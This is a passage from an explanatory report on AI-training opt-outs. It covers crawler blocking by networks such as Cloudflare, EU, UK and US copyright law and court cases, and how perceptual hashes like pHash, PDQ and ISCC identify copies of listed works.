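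A publisher who doesn't trust a crawler's operator can refuse to send the page. Many use a company such as Cloudflare, which receives each request before the website does and can check the declared name, the source address and signs of automated behaviour. Cloudflare then passes the request on, or returns an error, a puzzle meant for humans or decoy pages. If Cloudflare recognised and blocked Bytespider, the crawler would not get the illustrator's page even if it ignored her robots.txt.

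Such blocks were already common in 2024. In October of that year, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites, identifying themselves first as an ordinary browser and then as two Anthropic crawlers. About 14% of the sites blocked requests made under the crawlers' names. Only 2% of those sites had also named the two crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt alone miss most of these blocks. SEOmator, using Cloudflare's data, reports that the share of AI bots' requests that met a "forbidden" error rose from 5.9% in January 2026 to 13.0% in November.

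A network can block only the crawlers it can identify. A scraper that uses a browser's user-agent string and thousands of residential IP addresses is hard to distinguish from human readers. Engineers are working on cryptographic signatures that would let legitimate crawlers prove their identity. This would expose scrapers posing as GPTBot, but it would not help identify scrapers that pose as people.

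Google and Apple each use one crawler both for search and to gather training material, so a network cannot let the crawler in for search while blocking it for training. Site owners who want to stay in search results but keep their material out of training therefore still need robots.txt tokens such as Google-Extended, as Liu and colleagues concluded.

Cloudflare tried to force the companies to separate the two purposes. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that Cloudflare would classify AI visitors as search, agent or training. From 15 September, new domains would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements and admit search crawlers. Cloudflare reasoned that an advertisement shows that the owner wants human readers. Under the same plan, customers who blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot,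 unless they opted out of the change.

A small site could have disappeared from search as a result. Before the change was due, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed a claim, based on anecdotal evidence, that Cloudflare's AI block was already keeping Google from indexing websites.

Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot in September. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes the replacement, a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site refuse training and remain in search. When an owner blocks training, Cloudflare now writes the refusal into robots.txt for these companies' crawlers and lets them in. Google and Apple honour such refusals, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026). *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites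 refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Bing plans to do so from early 2027.

The change preserves search traffic, but it means that sites are once again asking some of the web's most important crawlers to comply instead of blocking them. According to Rijo, 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training, so many owners now depend on the companies that run these crawlers to keep their word. In the UK, the CMA's conduct requirement gives publishers legal protection against Google, but not against Apple or Microsoft.

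### Charging for each visit

A publisher that can refuse a crawler can also offer it access for a fee. Cloudflare opened a pay-per-crawl marketplace in July 2025, and TollBit sends bots to its own paywall. TollBit reported that visits to this paywall rose about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. That figure measures how many bots its customers turned away, not how many operators paid. An operator that doesn't want to pay can leave or try again through a scraping company.

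Payment per visit also suits AI services badly, because they reuse what they fetch. If a newspaper charges one cent per visit and an AI service answers 1,000 questions from one stored copy, the newspaper earns one cent. At one cent per answer, it would earn ten dollars. Chen and colleagues found that stored copies could last from about half an hour to more than a day, depending on the service, and that the services largely ignored publishers' instructions about how long to keep them.

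Cloudflare said in July 2026 that it would move to paying publishers by use, according to TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026). This would fix the mismatch, but uses are harder to count because the publisher's server receives no request when an AI system answers from a stored copy. The publisher would need figures from the AI company or from someone with access to its records.

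### Archives and researchers behind the same barrier

Network blocks also stop people who have nothing to do with AI training. Liu and colleagues excluded 1,487 of the 10,000 popular sites from their survey of blocking because those sites refused their automated browser even when it used an ordinary user-agent name. A block on CCBot likewise keeps pages from researchers who use Common Crawl.

Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. To be verified, an operator has to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. This is easy for a large search company but harder for a student with a short script or a volunteer saving pages from a site that is about to close. Lee and Becker acknowledge that a system built on identity may not reach beyond those "who can afford to be identifiable". A block on agents can also turn away a reader who has asked an assistant to summarise a page for private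 use.

Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. The IETF mailing list message *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* describes a robots.txt rule that kept crawlers away from public-domain material on a Library of Congress website. The rule did not reflect the Library's policy, but a deputy librarian could not get it removed. An archivist who learned this could ignore the file and save the pages, which would not be possible if a forgotten network block were keeping crawlers out.

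## When the law makes an opt-out binding

Ignoring robots.txt has legal consequences only where a law imposes them, and the most direct such law is the EU's. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, the exception for text and data mining stops applying once a rights holder has reserved a work "in an appropriate manner". The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) explains that a developer then needs authorisation to mine the work. If the developer mines it without authorisation, the illustrator could sue for infringement.

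The Council of the European Union notes that rights holders can opt out of Article 4 but not of Article 3, which covers mining for scientific research. A university with lawful access to the heron picture could therefore mine it for research despite the reservation on her site.

### Who may reserve a work, and in what form

The right to opt out belongs to the rights holder, who often doesn't run the website. According to Lawenda, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg treated a picture agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency held a licence under a contract with him. On that reasoning, a magazine that licensed the heron picture could reserve rights in it on the illustrator's behalf, but a blogger who copied it without asking could not.

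For material online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate manner of opting out. Recital 18, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, is stricter and accepts only machine-readable means. But it counts a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means, and lawyers usually write those in ordinary sentences. Both sides can therefore cite the recital in arguing whether a plain-language ban is enough.

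Member states added their own variations. Under German law, an online reservation is effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland's provision, in force since 2024, requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, while Slovakia's does not specify a format. Nearly all Polish opt-outs are bare lines in robots.txt, and a strict reader of the Polish text could object that these have no metadata.

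A plain-language ban may also work as a contract. The directive stops contracts from overriding the research exception but not from overriding Article 4, so a developer who accepts a website's terms can give up the right to mine it.

### What a developer must do

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy on reservations. The policy must provide for identifying them, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission's AI Office supervises this duty and gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

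The AI Office can act against a developer with a poor policy, but it doesn't award damages for a copied picture. The illustrator has to seek those in a national court, where she may also have to show that the copying took place in the EU, because copyright is territorial. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, providers should respect reservations wherever they train, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

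Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help demonstrate compliance. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, signatories promise that when they crawl the web they will follow robots.txt and any other machine-readable protocol that a standards organisation has adopted or that an EU-level process has generally agreed on. They also promise to publish information about their crawlers and let rights holders receive automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed.

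Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 53 still applies to both companies. Signing also does not protect a developer from a lawsuit. Under the Code's terms, following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and reservations of rights in other appropriate forms remain effective. A signatory could obey every robots.txt file it encounters and still infringe the rights of an artist who had put a valid opt-out tag inside an image.

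### The missing list of protocols

The Commission planned to tell developers which other protocols they must obey. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025), it would hold a consultation, then workshops to reach agreement, and then publish a list that it would review at least every two years. To qualify, a protocol had to be technically implementable and widely adopted by rights holders across the cultural sectors.

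The consultation closed in January 2026, and the Commission held a workshop on 2 June, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) from CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, an article from a technology industry group, reports that the participants disagreed and the Commission postponed the second workshop. There was still no list when Lawenda checked in October.

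The wide-adoption requirement may be hard for any new opt-out protocol to meet. TDMRep, for example, is still rare. Publishers have little reason to add a file that developers don't have to read, and developers can cite its low adoption as a reason not to read it.

The Disruptive Competition Project wants the Commission to rely on robots.txt and the IETF's work on it. It argues that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt and can contradict it, for example when a site reserves all mining in one file and admits GPTBot in the other. It also objects that anyone can alter the tags inside media files. A provenance record may show which camera took a photograph without showing who owns the copyright.

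Robots.txt has a worse defect than these for the illustrator, because she can edit the file on only one of the ten sites that show her picture. CEPIC has asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, which stays with the image until someone removes it. The industry group also complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. SCL reports that the Commission invited all signatories of the Code by default, which weakens that complaint.

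### What courts accept as machine-readable

Because there is no official list, courts have had to decide case by case. In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit organisation behind LAION-5B, for downloading one of his photographs. He had put it online through an agency whose website said in ordinary language that bots were banned. In 2021 LAION downloaded the photograph, checked that it matched its description, and added the link and description to a dataset.

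The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, so it didn't need to decide whether the ban was valid. It remarked in passing that software might be able to read such a ban. Lawenda quotes the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais, who thinks this view contradicts recital 18.

In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg also ruled for LAION, holding that the general mining exception covered the download. The judges described the machine-readability requirement as technology-neutral. According to the law firm Garrigues, they asked whether automated systems could reliably find, interpret and apply the reservation. Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021 could do this with the agency's ban.

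The date could prove important because a current language model can easily interpret a sentence that forbids bots. Wording that had no effect in 2021 might therefore have one today, even if the site owner hasn't changed it. But running a language model over every site's terms costs far more than reading robots.txt, and the Hamburg test doesn't settle how much of that expense a developer must bear.

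Whether an opt-out in a site's terms is binding matters for few websites. Lawenda looked for opt-outs in the terms pages of a random sample of sites and estimated that at most 0.092% of reachable sites in any of the five countries had one. In Germany, counting the sites that opted out only in their terms would raise the number of opt-outs by about 5%. The question matters more for picture agencies, which may cover millions of works with one page of terms.

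Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was an act of copying. Whether an exception justified it remained open. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, because the comparison yields information about whether the text and image match. The court has scheduled its decision for 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice instead of ruling, which would delay the outcome.

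A machine-readable signal can also be too narrow. In October 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam decided DPG Media v HowardsHome, which concerned a news service that reused publishers' RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles). Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* explains that the court read recital 18 as binding and required a machine-readable reservation. The court found the robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts agree, a newspaper that blocks GPTBot by name may have reserved no rights against a developer whose crawler it did not list.

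In December 2024, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine that had indexed a website. Neither this case nor the Dutch one concerned training a generative model, so both are only indirect evidence of how a court would rule on training.

### Like Company v Google

In the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google after the Gemini chatbot summarised one of its articles for a user. The company also alleged that Google had trained its models on its articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether the mining exception covers such training, and whether a chatbot's answers can infringe a press publisher's rights.

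The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave on 3 November 2026. He considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He still answered them, concluding that the exception generally permits training on protected works.

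Any copyright exception must also pass a three-step test: it must cover a special case, leave the normal exploitation of the work intact, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found that the test gave no reason to read the mining exception more narrowly, but described some of its views on hypothetical matters as provisional. If the judges adopt this reading, a developer will generally need no permission to train on a lawfully accessible work unless its owner has made a valid reservation. An owner who made a mistake in the form of an opt-out would then lose control over training altogether.

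Szpunar considers that a chatbot's answer may infringe if the chatbot obtained the article by evading an effective barrier, such as a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. In Like Company's example, Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this example probably fails the test.

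Google had argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejected this argument. In his view, a publisher doesn't consent to chatbots using its articles in their answers merely by failing to object. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

In GEMA v OpenAI, the Regional Court of Munich held in November 2025 that the text and data mining exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised and could reproduce. Under that ruling, a songwriter who never opted out could still object to such copies.

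### The United States

No US statute makes do-not-train requests generally binding. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work, and the publisher Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. A password or paywall is more likely to qualify for protection under this law because it keeps people out.

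US courts have also considered whether a site owner who does not use an available opt-out signal has given permission to copy. In Field v Google (2006), a writer knew that a tag on his pages would stop Google from offering stored copies of them, and chose not to add it. The court inferred that he had licensed the copies. In Associated Press v Meltwater (2013), another court refused to infer that a news-monitoring service had permission just because a site lacked a robots.txt block, since that would shift the burden from the copier to the owner.

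Most disputes over training instead depend on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission after a court weighs factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. An opt-out has little effect on that analysis, because the Supreme Court held in Campbell v Acuff-Rose (1994) that a refusal of permission does not count against a use that is otherwise fair.

Three trial judges reached different results in 2025:

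| Case | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v Ross | Not fair use | Ross used legal summaries to build a competing research tool, which was not a generative model |
| Bartz v Anthropic | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Training was highly transformative, whereas the library served as a general collection |
| Kadrey v Meta | Fair use on the evidence presented | The authors had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books |

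Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The judge in the Meta case said that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because large numbers of generated books could damage the market for books written by people. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so these cases gave developers no general permission to train. But neither of the judges who found training to be fair use counted lost training fees as market harm, which weakens the position of a publisher that opts out mainly to negotiate a fee.

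### Permission first, or silence as permission

The dispute underlying these cases is over what a developer may assume about people who have expressed no wish. Newton-Rex wants developers to ask first. Under an opt-out, he argues, the work of someone who would object but never hears of the option ends up in the training data anyway. Artists' low awareness of robots.txt supports his argument. Site owners also tend to keep a platform's preset choice, so the legal default will probably determine whether most works are used for training.

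Defenders of opt-outs can answer that many owners who stay silent don't mind, or would like AI systems to know about their work. Even if most are indifferent, the objection still applies to the minority who would have refused.

The Copyright Alliance, a US group that represents creators and copyright companies, opposes opt-outs on principle, arguing that copyright already requires permission and that an opt-out makes owners do the work of preventing unauthorised use. Critics add that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries from requiring formalities before authors can exercise their rights. The usual reply is that Article 4 leaves copyright in place and makes an exception for only one use of a work, which the treaty allows if the exception passes the three-step test. Szpunar's opinion supports this reply. Even so, requiring an artist to add a machine-readable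 tag to regain control over that use is close to imposing a formality.

The practical argument against requiring permission first is cost. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, finding each owner and agreeing terms at one dollar an image would cost 5.8 billion dollars before any artist received a fee. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that strict rules would also make it too risky to digitise and mine local archives, so smaller countries might lose the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture. He points out that copyright would still apply to what a model produces, even if the law left training unrestricted.

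Collective licences could cut the cost, because a society that represents many artists can license all their works at once. Developers could also use smaller, licensed collections, and Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained to certify companies that do so. Rules on outputs do not help the illustrator if she loses commissions to a model that draws new herons without copying hers. Biga concedes that easier access to training data leaves less for its owners, and considers this trade-off unavoidable under any rule.

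Open Future defends opt-outs on different grounds. It argues that a general duty to obtain permission would favour companies that can afford licences and publishers with large catalogues to sell, while small developers and public-interest projects would lose access to the open web. But opt-outs also favour large organisations, since popular sites use them far more often than ordinary sites do.

Supporters also expect opt-outs to lead to payment, since a developer who wants a reserved work has to negotiate for it. That works only if the developer needs the work enough to pay. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar's opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain. He says no competition authority has found that they can. The European Parliament concluded in March 2026 that existing EU law did not adequately address licensing for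 generative AI. The Commission is preparing a review of the directive, including its mining exceptions.

The UK government tried to adopt an opt-out and gave up. Existing UK law permits text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed allowing it for any purpose unless rights holders opted out, along with more transparency from developers. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in every case, and only 3% supported the government's plan. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation, so these figures don't measure public opinion. But they did show that the plan had not won over the creative industries, and it could not work as a compromise without their consent.

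In its March 2026 report, the UK government said it no longer had a preferred option, citing strong opposition and gaps in the evidence on economic effects. Commercial developers who train in the UK therefore still need permission, but those who train abroad may not. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion during a 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

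## Recognising copies by hash and fingerprint

Before developers can honour an opt-out, they have to find the work. Copies of the heron picture could be behind any of the links in LAION-5B, at any size and under any file name. Developers can look for copies by comparing short codes that they compute from the files. Few artists would accept the alternative, in which a registry gives every developer a copy of each listed picture to compare.

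### Exact copies and near-copies

The simplest such code is a cryptographic hash. Identical files always produce the same hash and different files practically never do, so a developer can look up each file's hash in a list with almost no risk of a false match. But changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely. If a blog shrinks the heron picture or converts it from JPEG to PNG, the new hash won't match the listed one.

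Police forces have the same problem, because known images keep turning up in slightly altered form. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) calls cryptographic hashes "completely useless" for finding similar material.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image generators, describes how its developers used a common one, pHash, to find duplicates. It has four steps:

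1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns. The result is a grid of numbers, one for the strength of each pattern.
3. Keep the 8 × 8 corner of the grid that holds the broadest patterns. These 64 numbers roughly describe where the large light and dark areas are.
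4. Compare each number with the median of the 64. Write 1 if it is higher and 0 if it is not.

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ. An example with eight invented values instead of 64 shows the last step and the comparison:

| Picture | Values | Median | Code | Bits that differ from the listed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed heron | 41, 3, 18, 26, −7, 16, 30, −2 | 17 | 10110010 | 0 |
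| Smaller copy | 40, 4, 16, 25, −6, 17, 29, −3 | 16.5 | 10010110 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | −12, 22, 35, 4, 19, −5, 2, 27 | 11.5 | 01101001 | 6 |

Shrinking the heron picture changed every value a little, but only the third and sixth crossed the median, so two bits differ. A developer who accepts up to two differing bits as a match would catch the copy and keep the unrelated picture. Raising this limit, called the threshold, catches more heavily altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

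### PDQ and ISCC

PDQ is similar to pHash but produces a longer code. Facebook built it for its own moderation and released it as open-source software in 2019. It keeps a 16 × 16 grid of values, which gives a 256-bit code. The codes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits. Dalins and colleagues report that PDQ's developers regard a distance of 30 or less as a confident match, while software documentation on pkg.go.dev gives a limit of 31. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, so users can discard the codes of pictures too plain to identify.

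The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) combines several codes for one file. The standard, ISO (2024), defines four main kinds of unit:

| Unit | Input | Effect of resizing the heron picture |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | The title and other descriptive information | None, if the title stays the same |
| Content-Code | The picture, text, sound or video itself | Little or none |
| Data-Code | The file's raw bytes | The code changes |
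| Instance-Code | The exact file | The code changes completely |

The Instance-Code is a cryptographic hash, so it can confirm that two files are identical. The Content-Code finds altered copies, and for images it closely resembles pHash. Anyone with the file can compute the same ISCC without asking a central office for a number. This is one reason the European Commission's study chose it for a possible EU registry.

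*TDM:AI*, by Richly and Posth, proposes attaching opt-outs to ISCC codes in public registries. Posth founded Liccium, a company that builds such registries. Unlike metadata, these fingerprints can't be stripped from a picture, because anyone can recompute them from the picture itself. But a website can alter the picture enough to change its code.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) estimates that computing PDQ codes for a million images costs about $1.29, not counting the work of opening the files. At that rate, 5 billion images would cost about $6,500. A list of 100 million PDQ codes would take up 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

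### False matches in a list of 100 million works

Suppose a registry holds 64-bit codes for 100 million works. A developer checks 5 billion images, none of which is a copy of a listed work, and counts two codes as a match if they differ in 8 bits or fewer. Suppose also that each bit is as random as a coin toss.

There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, possible codes. The number of codes within 8 bits of a given one is

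C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,8) ≈ 5.13 × 10⁹,

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that one unrelated image matches one listed work, p ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is tiny, but the developer compares each image with 100 million works. The chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7%.

The developer would therefore wrongly exclude about 137 million of the 5 billion images, more than the number of works on the list. Lowering the threshold to 4 bits would reduce this to about 18,000 images but would miss more altered copies.

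A longer code solves this part of the problem. With random 256-bit codes and a threshold of 31, the expected number of false matches across all 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

Many pictures share a layout, so the bits of their hash codes are not random. *MONET* shows groups of unrelated pictures whose pHash codes differ by a single bit. One group has a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Another has a shoe, a memory card and a drawing of a pill, each centred on white. If a catalogue photographer opted out, a developer using pHash to find copies could also drop other people's catalogue pictures.

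In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) measured how far real codes depart from chance. For each hashing method, they compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others. PDQ came close to chance, with distances that averaged 128 bits and had a standard deviation of 8.2, compared with 8 for random bits. Yet the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which would practically never happen by chance, even in about 50 million comparisons. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates beforehand, so this pair may have been two versions of one photograph.

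Code length alone doesn't prevent false matches. Wavehash and pHash both produce 64-bit codes, but Wavehash gave the same code to 5,527 of the photographs, while pHash gave the same code to no more than five.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprints on a list of 98,985 product photographs. For their main results, they set each threshold so that about one in 10 million unrelated pairs would match. At that rate, an unrelated image checked against a registry of 100 million works would match ten of them on average. To keep the chance of any false match to 1% or less, the registry would need a false-match rate of about one in 10 billion pairs, which is too low to measure with this benchmark. The 64-bit pHash and ISCC codes could not reach one in 100 million, because unrelated photographs had identical codes more often than that.

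Product photographs are hard to match because they have white backgrounds and repeated designs, so a registry of paintings or news pictures might do better. Results on the same benchmark also depend heavily on what counts as a false match. Online shops sell the same artwork on cases for different phone models, and the researchers removed most of these near-copies before scoring. When they left them in and counted them as separate works, they had to set much stricter thresholds, and every method found fewer than a quarter of the altered copies. An artist who lists a design would presumably want a match on every phone case, so a registry has to decide whether an entry covers one file or every version of a design.

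False matches may do less harm in training than elsewhere. A social network that acts on one may delete an innocent user's post, whereas a developer loses one image among billions. *MONET* discarded about 27 million images as duplicates to improve its dataset, so some developers already run the kind of comparison a registry would require. But false matches would remove some kinds of images more than others, and a model might see too few simple objects on plain backgrounds.

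### Which altered copies escape

McKeown and Buchanan also made seven kinds of altered copy of 250,000 photographs and compared their codes with those of the originals. For PDQ, which needs a distance of about 31 or less, the averages were:

| Change | Average number of differing bits, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Thumbnail of 96 pixels | 18 |
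| Small watermark in a corner | 26 |
| Crop of 5% from each side | 83 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

PDQ therefore works well on pictures that websites have altered automatically, but badly on pictures that people have edited in simple ways. The hash of a mirrored copy is as far from the original's hash as that of an unrelated picture, because mirroring moves the light and dark areas to the opposite side.

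Dalins and colleagues found the same pattern in 225,887 images from real police cases. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images were still within PDQ's threshold. Just over half fell outside it after the researchers added an opaque logo a quarter as long as the image's shorter side. Cropping even 5% of an image also pushed it past the threshold.

A developer can easily handle mirroring by computing a code for each of the eight ways to flip a picture or turn it by 90 degrees. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that this raised PDQ's detection rate from 49.5% to 54.6% with no loss of precision. The extra codes don't help with crops. Dalins and colleagues calculated that detecting crops would require a threshold near 60, which would produce many more false matches.

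The detection rates are averages over many edits the researchers chose, including hard ones such as placing the picture inside a screenshot. PDQ may therefore miss fewer than half the copies on the web, if most changes there are mild. The ISCC Image-Code, in its standard 64-bit form, found 42.7% of the copies. Every method handled compression and resizing almost perfectly, but when the researchers cropped pictures to the central 70% of each side, the ISCC found 12% of the copies and PDQ found none. Wolters Kluwer's claim that layered fingerprints survive compression, cropping and minor edits is therefore right about compression but too optimistic about cropping.

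Neural networks recognise more of these copies. They turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that changes little when someone crops or rotates the picture. DINOv2, a general-purpose network that companies may use freely, found 65.0% of the altered copies, and the best specialised copy detector found 75.5%. That detector's training data was licensed only for non-commercial use, so a commercial service could not simply adopt the detector.

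Matching by embedding also produces errors. *MONET* describes two bar charts with the same design but entirely different data. Their embeddings from SSCD, a copy-detection network, had a similarity of 0.92, well above the 0.75 threshold for removal, whereas pHash distinguished them.

An artist who relied on a perceptual hash to find copies would have to expect it to miss some, even if nearly every match were correct. *Dataset Collections* (2026) checked by hand 5,000 pairs of 3D medical scans that such a hash had compared. Of the pairs flagged as duplicates, 99% were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs that the hash had not flagged. Each unflagged pair was a scan and its closest candidate, so the share among random pairs would be far lower.

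A rights holder can also cause misses by registering the wrong version. Some picture agencies and artists hide an invisible watermark in the files they publish. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, adding one moved the ISCC code of 62.0% of images past the match threshold, compared with 0.3% for PDQ. The ISCC first trims plain borders from a picture, which lets it recognise a copy with added margins, but a faint watermark in a white background can change where it trims. If the illustrator adds such a watermark, she should register the marked file she publishes, not her clean original.

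Sound recordings need a code that can match an excerpt to the full recording. Chromaprint, an open-source audio fingerprint, stores a sequence of codes and matched every five-second excerpt of a 30-second music track. The ISCC Audio-Code condenses the whole file into one code and matched 10% of the excerpts. It would be of little use to a musician whose song plays in the background of short videos.

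All these are ordinary edits. Someone who sets out to evade a fingerprint can do so with changes too small to see.

### Lists of intimate and abusive images

Hash lists are already used to block images for reasons much stronger than copyright. StopNCII, which the UK charity SWGfL launched in 2021, serves adults who fear that someone will share intimate images of them without consent. The person selects a picture on their phone or computer, and software there computes its hash, so the picture never leaves the device. Participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, check what their users post against the hash and can remove matches.

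This arrangement depends on sharing hashes without sharing pictures. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) gives the same reason for exchanging hashes with other companies and non-profits. But a perceptual hash reveals something about its picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild thumbnails from hashes. Its reconstructions from PDQ hashes identified the right original among 5,000 in 0.2% of cases, ten times the rate of guessing. This leak is small, but it is a reason to limit who receives a list of hashes of intimate images.

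Child-protection organisations keep older and larger lists. Analysts at bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection review images of child sexual abuse and record their hashes. Many companies check images against such lists with PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft. PhotoDNA is free, but Microsoft restricts who may use it, so McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests. Outsiders therefore know less about its error rates than about PDQ's.

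These lists have already helped to clean a training dataset. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child abuse images. Because possessing such images is illegal, he could not download the files to look at them. He used LAION's scores for unsafe content to pick out likely links, then used PhotoDNA to check the linked images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them.

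LAION withdrew the dataset. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre then supplied hashes of known links and images, and LAION removed the 2,236 entries that matched. In August 2024 it released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. The clean-up could not change copies of the old dataset that people had already downloaded, or models they had trained on it.

An opt-out registry could work in much the same way, but it would lack two advantages of the child-protection lists. Trained analysts check each image before adding it to those lists, and the image is illegal wherever it appears. Anyone may submit an opt-out entry, and the work's owner may have licensed some copies for training. If the illustrator had sold a developer the right to train on her heron picture, a match alone would not show that the developer should remove it.

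### New pictures and reworded texts

A hash can identify copies of a listed file, but not new works that resemble it. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 other photographs of products already on their list. The perceptual hashes matched at most 0.1% of them to the listed photograph. This is the right result for a copy detector, since the photographs are different pictures. But it means that if an actor lists one portrait, the entry will not cover new photographs of her. A registry of faces needs embeddings that represent the person instead of the picture.

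Fingerprinting can't recognise a style either, for the same reason. Even if the illustrator listed all 40 of her heron pictures, a newly generated heron in her style would have a different code. A text fingerprint depends on the wording, so correcting a few spellings barely changes it, but a paraphrase that keeps every idea may share hardly any phrases with the original. In music, Chromaprint recognised only about 1% of recordings after their pitch was raised by two semitones, although a listener would know the tune at once.

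Keller, McCarthy and colleagues met this limit while designing an ISCC-based registry of works that anyone may reuse. *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1* (2025) explains that the codes can show that two files are similar but can't establish that both are versions of one work. A fingerprint opt-out is therefore less closely tied to the work than the term "work-based" suggests. If the magazine printed a tight crop of the heron and the wallpaper site flipped it, the illustrator may have to list those versions as well.

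## Central lists of works not to be trained on

A fingerprint helps an owner opt out only if developers have a list to check it against. The first large do-not-train list recorded web addresses instead of fingerprints. It belonged to Spawning, a start-up co-founded by the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, and grew out of a search site called Have I Been Trained.

### Spawning's Do Not Train Registry

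On Have I Been Trained, the illustrator could type her name or upload her heron picture, and the site would show similar images from LAION-5B. She could then mark her own. A browser extension let owners list images from other pages. The German digital industry association Bitkom objected in *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) that neither method scales. If she had 40 pictures online at ten addresses each and spent 30 seconds on every entry, listing them all would take more than three hours, not counting the time to find them.

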